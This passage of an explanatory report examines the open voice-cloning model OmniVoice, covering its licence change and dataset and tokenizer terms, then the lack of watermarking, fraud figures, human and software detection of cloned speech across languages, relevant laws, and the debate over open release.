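People who downloaded the weights before the change may still have the right to use them commercially. Apache 2.0 describes its permissions as perpetual and irrevocable, so a company with a copy from April can argue that April's terms still apply. The counterargument is that Xiaomi could grant only the rights it had, which may not have included the right to license the weights for commercial use if Emilia's terms ruled that out. Apache 2.0 also doesn't guarantee that the licensor holds the necessary rights, so a company relying on an early copy takes that risk itself.

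### What non-commercial use covers

CC-BY-NC lets people copy, share and adapt the weights if they credit the source and their purpose isn't mainly commercial. This restriction depends on the purpose of the use, not the type of user. A teacher may make listening exercises for a class, but a university isn't exempt if it sells audiobooks made with the model.

Fazzbro's app *OmniVoice Studio* is built on the model. The app's own code is under Apache 2.0, and the app downloads the weights from Xiaomi's page the first time it runs. Fazzbro tells users that, under the model's terms, they need permission from the copyright holders to deploy the weights commercially, make money from them or put them behind a paid service.

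The licence is less clear about selling finished audio. Creative Commons designed its licences for works such as photographs and songs, and they mainly govern copying and sharing. Someone who sells an audiobook narrated by OmniVoice shares the audio, not the weights. But to make it, they had to copy the weights onto a computer for a commercial purpose, which the licence doesn't allow. A cautious publisher would not sell the audiobook.

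The restriction also means that the weights aren't open source in the usual sense, which requires that people can use the work for any purpose, so "open weights" is a more accurate term.

### Why Emilia is restricted and Emilia-YODAS isn't

The *Emilia Dataset Terms of Access* limit the collection to "non-commercial research and educational purposes". Only Emilia is an obstacle, though the user who raised the issue also named Emilia-YODAS. In *Request to use Emilia-Yodas voice*, a representative of Amphion, the group behind both collections, confirmed that Emilia-YODAS is under CC-BY-4.0, which allows commercial use with credit. Amphion also suggested how to word the credit for a voice trained on the data.

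The two collections have different licences because their audio comes from different sources. Emilia's speech comes from podcasts, talk shows and other online media, and the original owners kept the copyright. Emilia-YODAS builds on YODAS, a collection of YouTube videos that their uploaders had marked with a Creative Commons licence allowing reuse. This licence is a firmer basis for commercial use, though an uploader can apply it to a video that includes someone else's work.

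Emilia covers only six languages, all among the best-resourced, yet its recordings are part of the reason the model is restricted in all 646. Zhu and colleagues could in principle train another version without Emilia. Training takes less than ten days, and Emilia-YODAS or other permissively licensed collections could replace some of the lost speech. But they name Emilia only as an example of a restricted collection, so there must be others. Without a full list, nobody outside the team can tell how much audio a commercial version would lose, or in which languages.

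### Does a dataset's licence bind the model?

Xiaomi's change of licence doesn't show whether the law required the change. The legal issue involves three separate questions: what terms the people who trained the model agreed to, whether copyright in the recordings extends to the weights, and whether those terms or that copyright bind someone who only downloads the model.

The case for a binding restriction is strongest on the first question. Anyone who accepts Emilia's terms agrees to use the collection only for non-commercial research and education. Training a commercial model on the collection could therefore break that agreement, even if the weights contain no trace of any recording. It may also infringe copyright, since training involves copying the recordings and CC-BY-NC permits copying only for non-commercial purposes.

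On the other side, copyright protects a recording, not the general patterns of speech a network learns from many recordings. If the weights aren't a copy or adaptation of the audio, the dataset's licence doesn't obviously apply to them. Some countries also allow copying for data analysis without the owner's permission under certain conditions, and Creative Commons licences don't restrict uses that the law already allows. Any agreement made when requesting Emilia normally binds only the parties to it, not someone who just downloads the weights.

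Even if that argument is right, OmniVoice's current users still face Xiaomi's own non-commercial licence on the weights. The argument matters more to companies that train new models and to those that kept a copy of the weights from when they were under the Apache licence. It is also unclear whether Xiaomi's licence has a legal basis, because copyright may not protect weights whose values a computer sets during training.

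Dataset publishers treat the question inconsistently. The speech dataset GigaSpeech 2 is limited to the same non-commercial purposes as Emilia, but its publishers also tell users that recognition models trained on it "may be eligible for commercial license". In *Question on the dataset license*, Chalermdej asked how both could be true and whether the offer extended to TTS. The offer implies that a model can have different terms from its data, but that developers should ask first.

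Amphion seems to take the restriction on its own Emilia data seriously for models trained on it too. When hrdixon asked about a commercial licence for a speech model in *Commercial License?*, another user doubted that one was possible because the model was trained on Emilia. Amphion didn't dispute this and offered a different model for commercial use, but it didn't give a reason.

### The tokenizer's separate licence

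A permissive licence for the weights wouldn't be enough to make OmniVoice free for every business, because the model can't produce sound without Boson AI's tokenizer. Boson's card for *Higgs TTS 2*, the speech system the tokenizer was built for, refers readers to a licence file, but the tokenizer has a separate page. Mixpeek's catalogue entry, *higgs-audio-v2-tokenizer*, repeats the tokenizer's Hugging Face labels and gives its licence as "other". Hugging Face uses this label for terms outside its standard list, which includes Apache 2.0.

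Genpio, which chose a different tokenizer partly for legal reasons, lists four conditions in the Boson Higgs Audio 2 Community License:

- A service with more than 100,000 active users a year has to request a broader licence.
- Users must follow the acceptable use policy of Llama 3, Meta's text model.
- They may not use the output to improve other large language models.
- They must display a notice crediting Boson.

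Genpio assumes that this licence covers the tokenizer as well as the speech system. That is plausible, but the Llama condition makes more sense for the speech system, which Boson built on a Llama model, than for the tokenizer, which it trained from scratch. Genpio also offers a competing model, so it has an interest in presenting Boson's terms as a burden. Anyone planning a large service should read the tokenizer's own licence file.

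If the user limit does apply, a popular free app could exceed it without earning any revenue. The condition on output could affect researchers who use OmniVoice to generate training data, as the LuxSQA project did, if the system they train counts as a large language model.

A successor to OmniVoice might be subject to stricter terms. Boson AI released the next version of its speech system, Higgs Audio v3, under a research and non-commercial licence, and requires a separate agreement for any hosted or revenue-generating use.

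### Nearly a million downloads a month

Hugging Face counted 951,446 downloads of OmniVoice in the month to 24 August 2026, or about 32,000 a day, up from 22,000 a day in the first three weeks after release. Downloads grew despite the non-commercial licence, although they might have grown faster without it. The count overstates the number of users, because a server that downloads the files every time it starts can be counted repeatedly.

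By the same date, other developers had published 50 fine-tunes (versions trained further on new data), 18 adapters (small sets of extra weights that change the model's behaviour) and 28 quantizations (compressed copies). Hugging Face also listed 100 Spaces (web apps that run on the site) using OmniVoice. Five days later, the page for *OmnivoiceTTS-NV38k-v2*, a fine-tune by Ex0TiiC, put the number of fine-tunes at 51. The number of derivatives is weak evidence of how many people use them. Ex0TiiC's version, for example, which was trained on a collection of laughs, sighs and similar sounds, has an empty description and had six downloads in the previous month.

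phoonnx keeps the non-commercial terms because its files are only a conversion of Xiaomi's weights. But two other conversions, both called *OmniVoice GGUF* after a file format for running models on ordinary computers, were still labelled with the old Apache 2.0 licence in mid-July. One of their pages describes this as the same licence as the original. The other also lists the Higgs tokenizer under Apache 2.0, which conflicts with the tokenizer's own label.

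Converting a file doesn't give a developer new rights over the weights inside it. If these developers copied the weights before the change, they could argue that their label is still valid. Someone who downloads a conversion today can't easily tell when the developer copied the weights, and may build a product that relies on permission Xiaomi no longer gives.

### A model trained to avoid the restrictions

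Genpio took OmniVoice's design but not its weights. The company says it started from random weights and trained on seven public datasets, which don't include Emilia or anything under a non-commercial licence. It also replaced Boson's tokenizer with the Descript Audio Codec, which has the permissive MIT licence. Apache 2.0 allows all of this because it covers the code that defines the network.

Genpio's model is less open than OmniVoice. Genpio reviews each request for the weights by hand, rejects people who don't identify themselves and state a purpose, and can withdraw access later. Avoiding the restricted data left Genpio free to use the model commercially, but approved users need a separate agreement to do so. The model had four downloads in the month before its page was last saved.

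Genpio's choice of data probably also lowers quality. Its seven collections total about 52,000 hours, less than a tenth of OmniVoice's data, and about 50,000 of those hours are audiobooks in eight European languages. It has under 200 hours of Mandarin, compared with more than 100,000 for OmniVoice. Starting with Qwen3's weights made OmniVoice's speech clearer, but Genpio didn't use them, although Qwen3's Apache 2.0 license posed no problem.

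Genpio gives no error rates or similarity scores for its model. It lists the same features as OmniVoice, including whispering and tags for laughter, and the same top speed. It doesn't explain how the model learned to whisper and laugh from collections of mostly read-aloud speech. Since the weights aren't public, outsiders can't easily test these features or confirm that the model was trained from scratch.

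Several of Genpio's collections are under CC-BY-SA, which requires anyone who shares an adapted version of the data to use the same licence. If a trained model counts as an adaptation, Genpio couldn't keep its own terms on the weights it shares. The company says data licences "do not restrict the trained weights", but acknowledges that this is "not settled law". This view is consistent with avoiding Emilia, because a non-commercial condition may forbid the training itself, while a share-alike condition applies only when someone shares an adaptation.

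### An accusation of uncredited reuse

The opposite complaint, *Model appears to be Omnivoice's work*, alleges that another speech model on Hugging Face consists of OmniVoice's 612.6 million parameters plus an adapter of 101.8 million, with no credit to Xiaomi. Its original title also asked how the model could be under Apache 2.0 when OmniVoice's weights are non-commercial, but therysin, who posted the complaint, later removed that question. The model's developer hadn't replied by 5 September.

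The matching size is weaker evidence than it seems, because it follows from OmniVoice's published design. With the settings that Genpio lists, the 28 layers have 440.5 million parameters, the text embeddings have 155.3 million, and the audio embeddings and prediction heads have 16.8 million, for a total of 612.6 million. A new model trained with OmniVoice's code and the same settings would have exactly that many parameters, so the match suggests the same architecture but not necessarily the same weights.

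Comparing the weights would provide much stronger evidence. Two separate training runs on different data produce different values, even if both start from Qwen3. If all 612.6 million values were identical to Xiaomi's, copying would be the only realistic explanation. therysin's complaint doesn't include such a comparison.

If the allegation is true, the developer could defend the Apache label for weights copied from Xiaomi before the summer. The date would matter less for the missing credit, because CC-BY-NC requires attribution and Apache 2.0 requires anyone who redistributes a work to include the licence and keep the existing copyright notices.

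## What limits cloning a voice without consent?

Very little in OmniVoice itself stops a user from cloning someone's voice without consent. Zhu and colleagues forbid it in a disclaimer, but the documented software has no step for checking consent, and its instructions mention no watermark to identify cloned speech as synthetic. The other limits are listeners' ability to recognize synthetic speech, detection software and the law. Researchers have tested listeners and detectors mostly on English and a few other large languages, so much less is known about how well they do in the other languages OmniVoice supports.

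### A disclaimer and no documented safeguards

In the disclaimer, Zhu and colleagues prohibit "unauthorized voice cloning, voice impersonation, fraud, scams" and anything else illegal or unethical. They make users responsible for obeying local law and accept no liability for misuse. The first version, which the account zhu-han added to the model card, also limited the project to academic research, but the current version doesn't.

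The disclaimer is separate from the CC-BY-NC licence, which does not prohibit impersonation. It is therefore unclear whether someone who ignores the disclaimer loses the right to use the weights. Fraudsters are breaking the law anyway, so the disclaimer probably protects the developers more than it deters criminals.

The OmniVoice software accepts any clip the user supplies. As of November 2026, the project's instructions mention no watermark, consent check or list of blocked speakers. The code could add an undocumented watermark, but outsiders such as banks and newspapers would have no way to look for it.

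### What other developers chose

Resemble AI's software for Chatterbox, an open voice-cloning model released before OmniVoice, adds an inaudible watermark called PerTh to every file it generates. Resemble also publishes the program that detects the watermark.

Xiaomi could also have used an existing watermark. Meta presented AudioSeal in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024), almost two years before OmniVoice came out. AudioSeal consists of two networks trained together, one to add the mark and one to find it. The second can show which part of a recording is synthetic, which helps when someone has inserted a few false words into a real speech.

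Microsoft went furthest in restricting its model, VibeVoice. It released the open model for long conversations in August 2025, with a watermark and an audible notice that AI had generated the speech. Within two weeks it disabled the code repository because people had used the model in ways Microsoft hadn't intended. Other developers already had copies and kept sharing them.

Companies that run cloning on their own servers can check for consent before they generate anything, such as by asking the speaker to read a random sentence aloud and comparing that voice with the clip to be cloned. But when Consumer Reports examined six cloning products in March 2025, it found that four of them, ElevenLabs, Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT, had no technical check on consent for the cloning it tried. Users only had to tick a box or make a similar declaration. The other two, Descript and Resemble, made unauthorised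 cloning harder.

### Why safeguards in open code don't last

A hosted service keeps its model on its own computers, so users can't skip its checks. With an open model, the user controls the computer and can change any part of the program, including a consent check or the step that adds a watermark. Developers can train a watermark into the model, which makes it harder to remove, but they can't supervise what users do with the weights. *Voice Cloning Watermarking*, an overview of the main techniques by the voice software company VoxBooster, concludes that none is secure against a determined attacker who can process the audio freely.

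A default watermark is still useful because most people never change the default. It would identify many casual fakes, such as a student's clip of a teacher, and let platforms label them automatically, but it wouldn't stop an organised fraud ring.

Watermarks can also make detectors of synthetic speech less reliable. In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller (2026) warns that if only synthetic speech is watermarked, a detector can learn to rely on the watermark instead of the traces that synthesis leaves in the sound. It could then classify OmniVoice's unmarked speech as real. Müller works for Resemble, which promotes watermarking, so the warning goes against the company's interest.

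### How much fraud involves cloned voices?

Official figures don't separate voice cloning from other uses of AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints about AI in 2025, involving methods such as voice clones, fake profiles, forged identity documents and videos. Losses came to nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about 4% of all reported losses, or roughly $40,000 per complaint.

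The FBI counted complaints that mentioned AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, so the total depends on what victims noticed and wrote down. Some probably mistook a human impersonator for AI, and others never realised that a voice was synthetic. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks the total may be too low.

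Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI losses. That leaves about $261 million for everything else, including calls in which a scammer uses a relative's cloned voice to beg for money. Reported losses from such calls in 2025 can't have been much higher than that, and were probably far lower. By comparison, the complaint centre (IC3) recorded $3 billion in losses from business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a colleague or supplier.

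The harm to individual victims can still be severe. Older adults lost $352 million of the AI total, according to AARP, the American organisation for people over 50. In October 2026, scammers cloned a young woman's voice and used it to convince her mother that they had kidnapped her. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports a marketing professor's advice that families agree on a safe word. A safe word works in any language and against any cloning model, if people remember to ask for it.

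None of these accounts names OmniVoice, but that is weak evidence that nobody has misused it. The victim of a fraudulent phone call can't tell which program produced the voice, and without a known watermark, an investigator would struggle to find out.

### Can people hear the difference?

Often they can't. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments about English clips. Half the clips were real, and the others came from 138 systems for synthesising or converting speech. Players could replay each clip before deciding, and the game told them the answer after every round:

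| | 2021 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes correctly identified | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips correctly identified | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Accuracy of a software detector | 95.5% | 94.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. People caught nearly as many fakes as five years earlier but wrongly rejected many more real recordings. Müller and Choong conclude that growing distrust of real speech may be a bigger danger than deception. The 2026 game included real clips from a collection that didn't exist in 2021, so harder clips may explain part of the drop.

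Practice helped a little. Players got 67% right in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15. Native English speakers did no better than others, and age made little difference.

The type of system mattered more. Players caught 76.8% of fakes from one family of non-autoregressive systems, which includes F5-TTS, but 65.9% from autoregressive language models and 61.3% from commercial services. OmniVoice doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups, because it is non-autoregressive but generates tokens, like the language models. Listeners in OmniVoice's own tests preferred its speech to real recordings, which suggests that its fakes would be hard to catch.

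A scam call differs from the game. The victim knows the real voice, which should make a clone easier to detect, but hears the clone over a phone line and under pressure, which should make it harder. The game doesn't show which effect is stronger.

### Do detectors recognise OmniVoice?

Rai, Kumar J and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Spontaneous Speech Detection*, tested this directly. They generated speech in up to nine Indian languages with OmniVoice and three other systems, then trained small detectors on different mixtures of it, together with real recordings. The last column gives results for two further systems that no detector had trained on:

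| Synthetic speech used in training | OmniVoice speech caught | Speech from two unseen systems caught |
|---|---|---|
| Indic VITS | 0.7% | 10.7% |
| Meta M4 | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Indic VITS and Meta M4 | 1.9% | 22.5% |
| Indic F5 | 81.3% | 7.6% |
| OmniVoice | 99.7% | 28.6% |
| OmniVoice and Indic VITS | 99.4% | 49.1% |
| All four | 99.7% | 51.1% |

A detector not trained on OmniVoice's speech could miss almost all of it. Detectors trained on it caught more than 99% of it and wrongly flagged only about 1% of real recordings, so the speech contains clear traces that a detector can learn to recognize.

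Indic F5 was the exception, probably because its speech resembles OmniVoice's. Rai and colleagues measured the distances between the systems in Whisper's internal representation, which the detectors used as input. OmniVoice was 1.9 units from Indic F5, 2.5 from Indic VITS and 2.7 from Meta M4.

A detector trained only on OmniVoice speech caught nearly three times as much unseen speech as one trained on any other single system. Even a detector trained on the best mixture of systems missed almost half of that speech, so training on current systems doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch speech from future ones.

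Larger detectors do much better on standard tests. *VeriSpoof* (Xiao and Dang, 2026) reports an equal error rate of 2.14% across 14 test sets. This is the share of fakes a detector misses when it is set to wrongly flag the same share of real recordings. The paper also found that labels naming the system behind each fake were important for speech rebuilt from audio tokens, as OmniVoice's is. The error rate on one such test set was 2.2% with these labels, but 12.6% with five times as many recordings labelled only as real or fake.

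*Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's report on its own detector, reports an error rate of just 0.14% on ASVspoof 5, a set of 680,774 recordings that includes speech sent over phones and Bluetooth.

Even with such low error rates, a detector can flag more genuine callers than fakes when fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 calls to a bank use a cloned voice. A detector with a 2.14% error rate would catch about 98 of them but also flag about 2,140 genuine customers. A second detector, with a 0.14% error rate, would flag about 140 genuine customers. A bank could use the second detector to decide whom to question further, but shouldn't hang up on everyone it flags.

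### Languages that detectors haven't learned

OmniVoice can generate speech in hundreds of languages that have few or no collections of fake speech for training detectors. *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language affects detection by running 11 public detectors on 2,732 hours of synthetic speech in 66 languages. The speech came from 24 systems older than OmniVoice.

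Detection rates varied widely between languages, even for speech from the same system. One detector caught nearly all the Danish speech from a system called Piper and almost none of the Welsh. Another caught 95% of fakes in Marathi and 5% in Nepali.

Ten of the 11 detectors caught a slightly higher share of fakes in low-resource languages than across all 66 languages, perhaps because simpler systems produced much of that speech. The test contained no real recordings, so it can't show how often a detector would mistake a real recording of a Welsh speaker for a fake. The detector with the highest average catch rate, 90%, had wrongly flagged 41% of the real recordings used to set its threshold.

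*Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Um and Kim, 2026) tests audio deepfake detectors on languages left out of their training, using Hindi, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Malay. The average error rate on held-out languages was 4.1% when one language was held out and 14.7% when five were. A detector based on Meta's MMS, trained on one language and tested on another, had an error rate of 2.9% when both came from the same region and 10.5% when one was South Asian and the other Southeast Asian. Subtracting the part of the signal that depends on language lowered the 14.7% average to 12.4%.

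Similar gaps appear with other training languages. *SpeechFake* (2025) trained detectors on English and Chinese and found that they did noticeably worse in other languages, especially French and Hindi, even though the fakes came from systems the detectors had been trained on. Moreno, Lima and colleagues (2025) found that the performance of a detector trained only on English differed widely across ten languages. *DeepFense* (El Kheir, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 400 detectors and found that even strong ones showed severe bias by language, the speaker's gender and audio quality.

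An unfamiliar system may still be a bigger obstacle for detectors than an unfamiliar language. *SPADE* (2026) found this using real recordings with synthetic passages inserted. It also found that variety in training helps. Detectors trained on any one of five languages had error rates of 12% to 29% on Japanese, compared with 8.9% for a detector trained on all five.

This is encouraging for OmniVoice, since a detector trained on its traces in 20 or 30 languages might recognise them in the rest. Rai and colleagues' results cover only a few Indian languages, so they can't confirm this, but anyone with OmniVoice's weights could test it.

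Language coverage also affects who can commit fraud. The security company Recorded Future (2023) warned that services such as ElevenLabs made impersonation easier for inexperienced criminals who spoke English. OmniVoice could do the same in languages that no cloning model covered before. Its uneven quality and foreign accents offer some protection, but a short call in a distressed voice can fool someone without perfect pronunciation.

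### What the law requires

Fraud is a crime whatever tool the criminal uses. Newer rules also impose duties on companies that build and run voice software, but who must comply varies from rule to rule.

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio to give the output a machine-readable mark that identifies it as artificial. The Act leaves the choice of technique open, although VoxBooster describes the requirement as mandatory watermarking. Deployers, meaning those who use a system professionally, must disclose that a deepfake is artificial, with lighter requirements for obvious art or satire. Neither duty applies to private users.

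The Act exempts much open-source software from its requirements, but not from Article 50. A company that offers an OmniVoice-based app in Europe therefore has to mark its output. It is less clear whether Xiaomi has to do the same, because the duty applies to "AI systems" and a set of downloadable weights may not count as one.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market until 2 February 2027 to add the marking. OmniVoice came out in March 2026, so its deadline depends on the final text of that amendment.

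China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and mainly bind online services. A service that generates speech must add an audible notice or sound cue and record in the file's metadata that the speech is artificial. Platforms that distribute content must check for this metadata, and users who post synthetic speech must declare that it is synthetic. No one may maliciously remove or forge the labels.

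An earlier Chinese regulation, in force since January 2023, requires services that let people edit voices to prompt users to inform the person concerned and get that person's separate consent. It doesn't require anyone to check that users have done so. The rule also applies to companies that provide the technology behind such a service, which could include Xiaomi.

In the United States, state law provides most of the protection for a person's voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers simulated voices as well as real recordings and lets people sue those who use their voice without permission. It also applies to makers of software whose main purpose is unauthorised imitation, but OmniVoice probably falls outside that provision because it has many legitimate uses. The federal communications regulator ruled in February 2024 that robocalls with AI-generated voices need the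 recipient's prior consent. This requirement applies to the caller, not the software's developer. The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, proposed a national right to control digital copies of one's voice.

These laws work best against companies that authorities can identify and find. A criminal who runs OmniVoice at home and calls from another country can ignore all the marking rules at little extra risk.

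### The argument over open release

Zhu and colleagues justify an open model by pointing to the languages that other cloning systems leave out. A commercial service has little reason to support a language with few paying customers, but speakers of that language can test and improve an open model themselves. Paul and Fuji could make their Bengali customer-service recordings with an open model, with the consent of the woman whose voice they cloned.

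Cloning from a short clip can also help people who have lost their speech. In March 2024, OpenAI described how doctors had used Voice Engine, a cloning model it kept closed, to recreate the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour from a video she had made for a school project. Older methods would have needed far more recorded speech than she had.

OpenAI limited Voice Engine to a small group of partners because of the risk of impersonation. It required them to get the speaker's consent, and it watermarked the audio. It also argued that any wide release should include a check that the original speaker had agreed and a blocklist of prominent people's voices. Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice reflects a similar view. Neither the consent check nor the blocklist can be enforced once a model's weights are public.

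In Müller and Choong's game, commercial services produced the most convincing fakes, so keeping a model closed doesn't make its output easier to recognise. But the companies that run these services can keep records and close a fraudster's account, which Xiaomi can't do with a downloaded copy of OmniVoice.

OmniVoice probably adds little risk in English and Chinese, because criminals could already choose from several open cloning models of similar quality. The benefit and the danger are both greatest in languages that had no such model. Rai and colleagues' results show that the release gives researchers what they need to train detectors for those languages. But someone has to train them for each group of languages, and criminals can use OmniVoice in the meantime.

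None of the arguments for openness explains why OmniVoice has no watermark. Chatterbox is open and has one, and Bengali call centres and hospital patients could still use OmniVoice if it applied AudioSeal or a similar watermark by default. Researchers who train detectors would need to be able to turn the watermark off, because of the shortcut that Müller describes.
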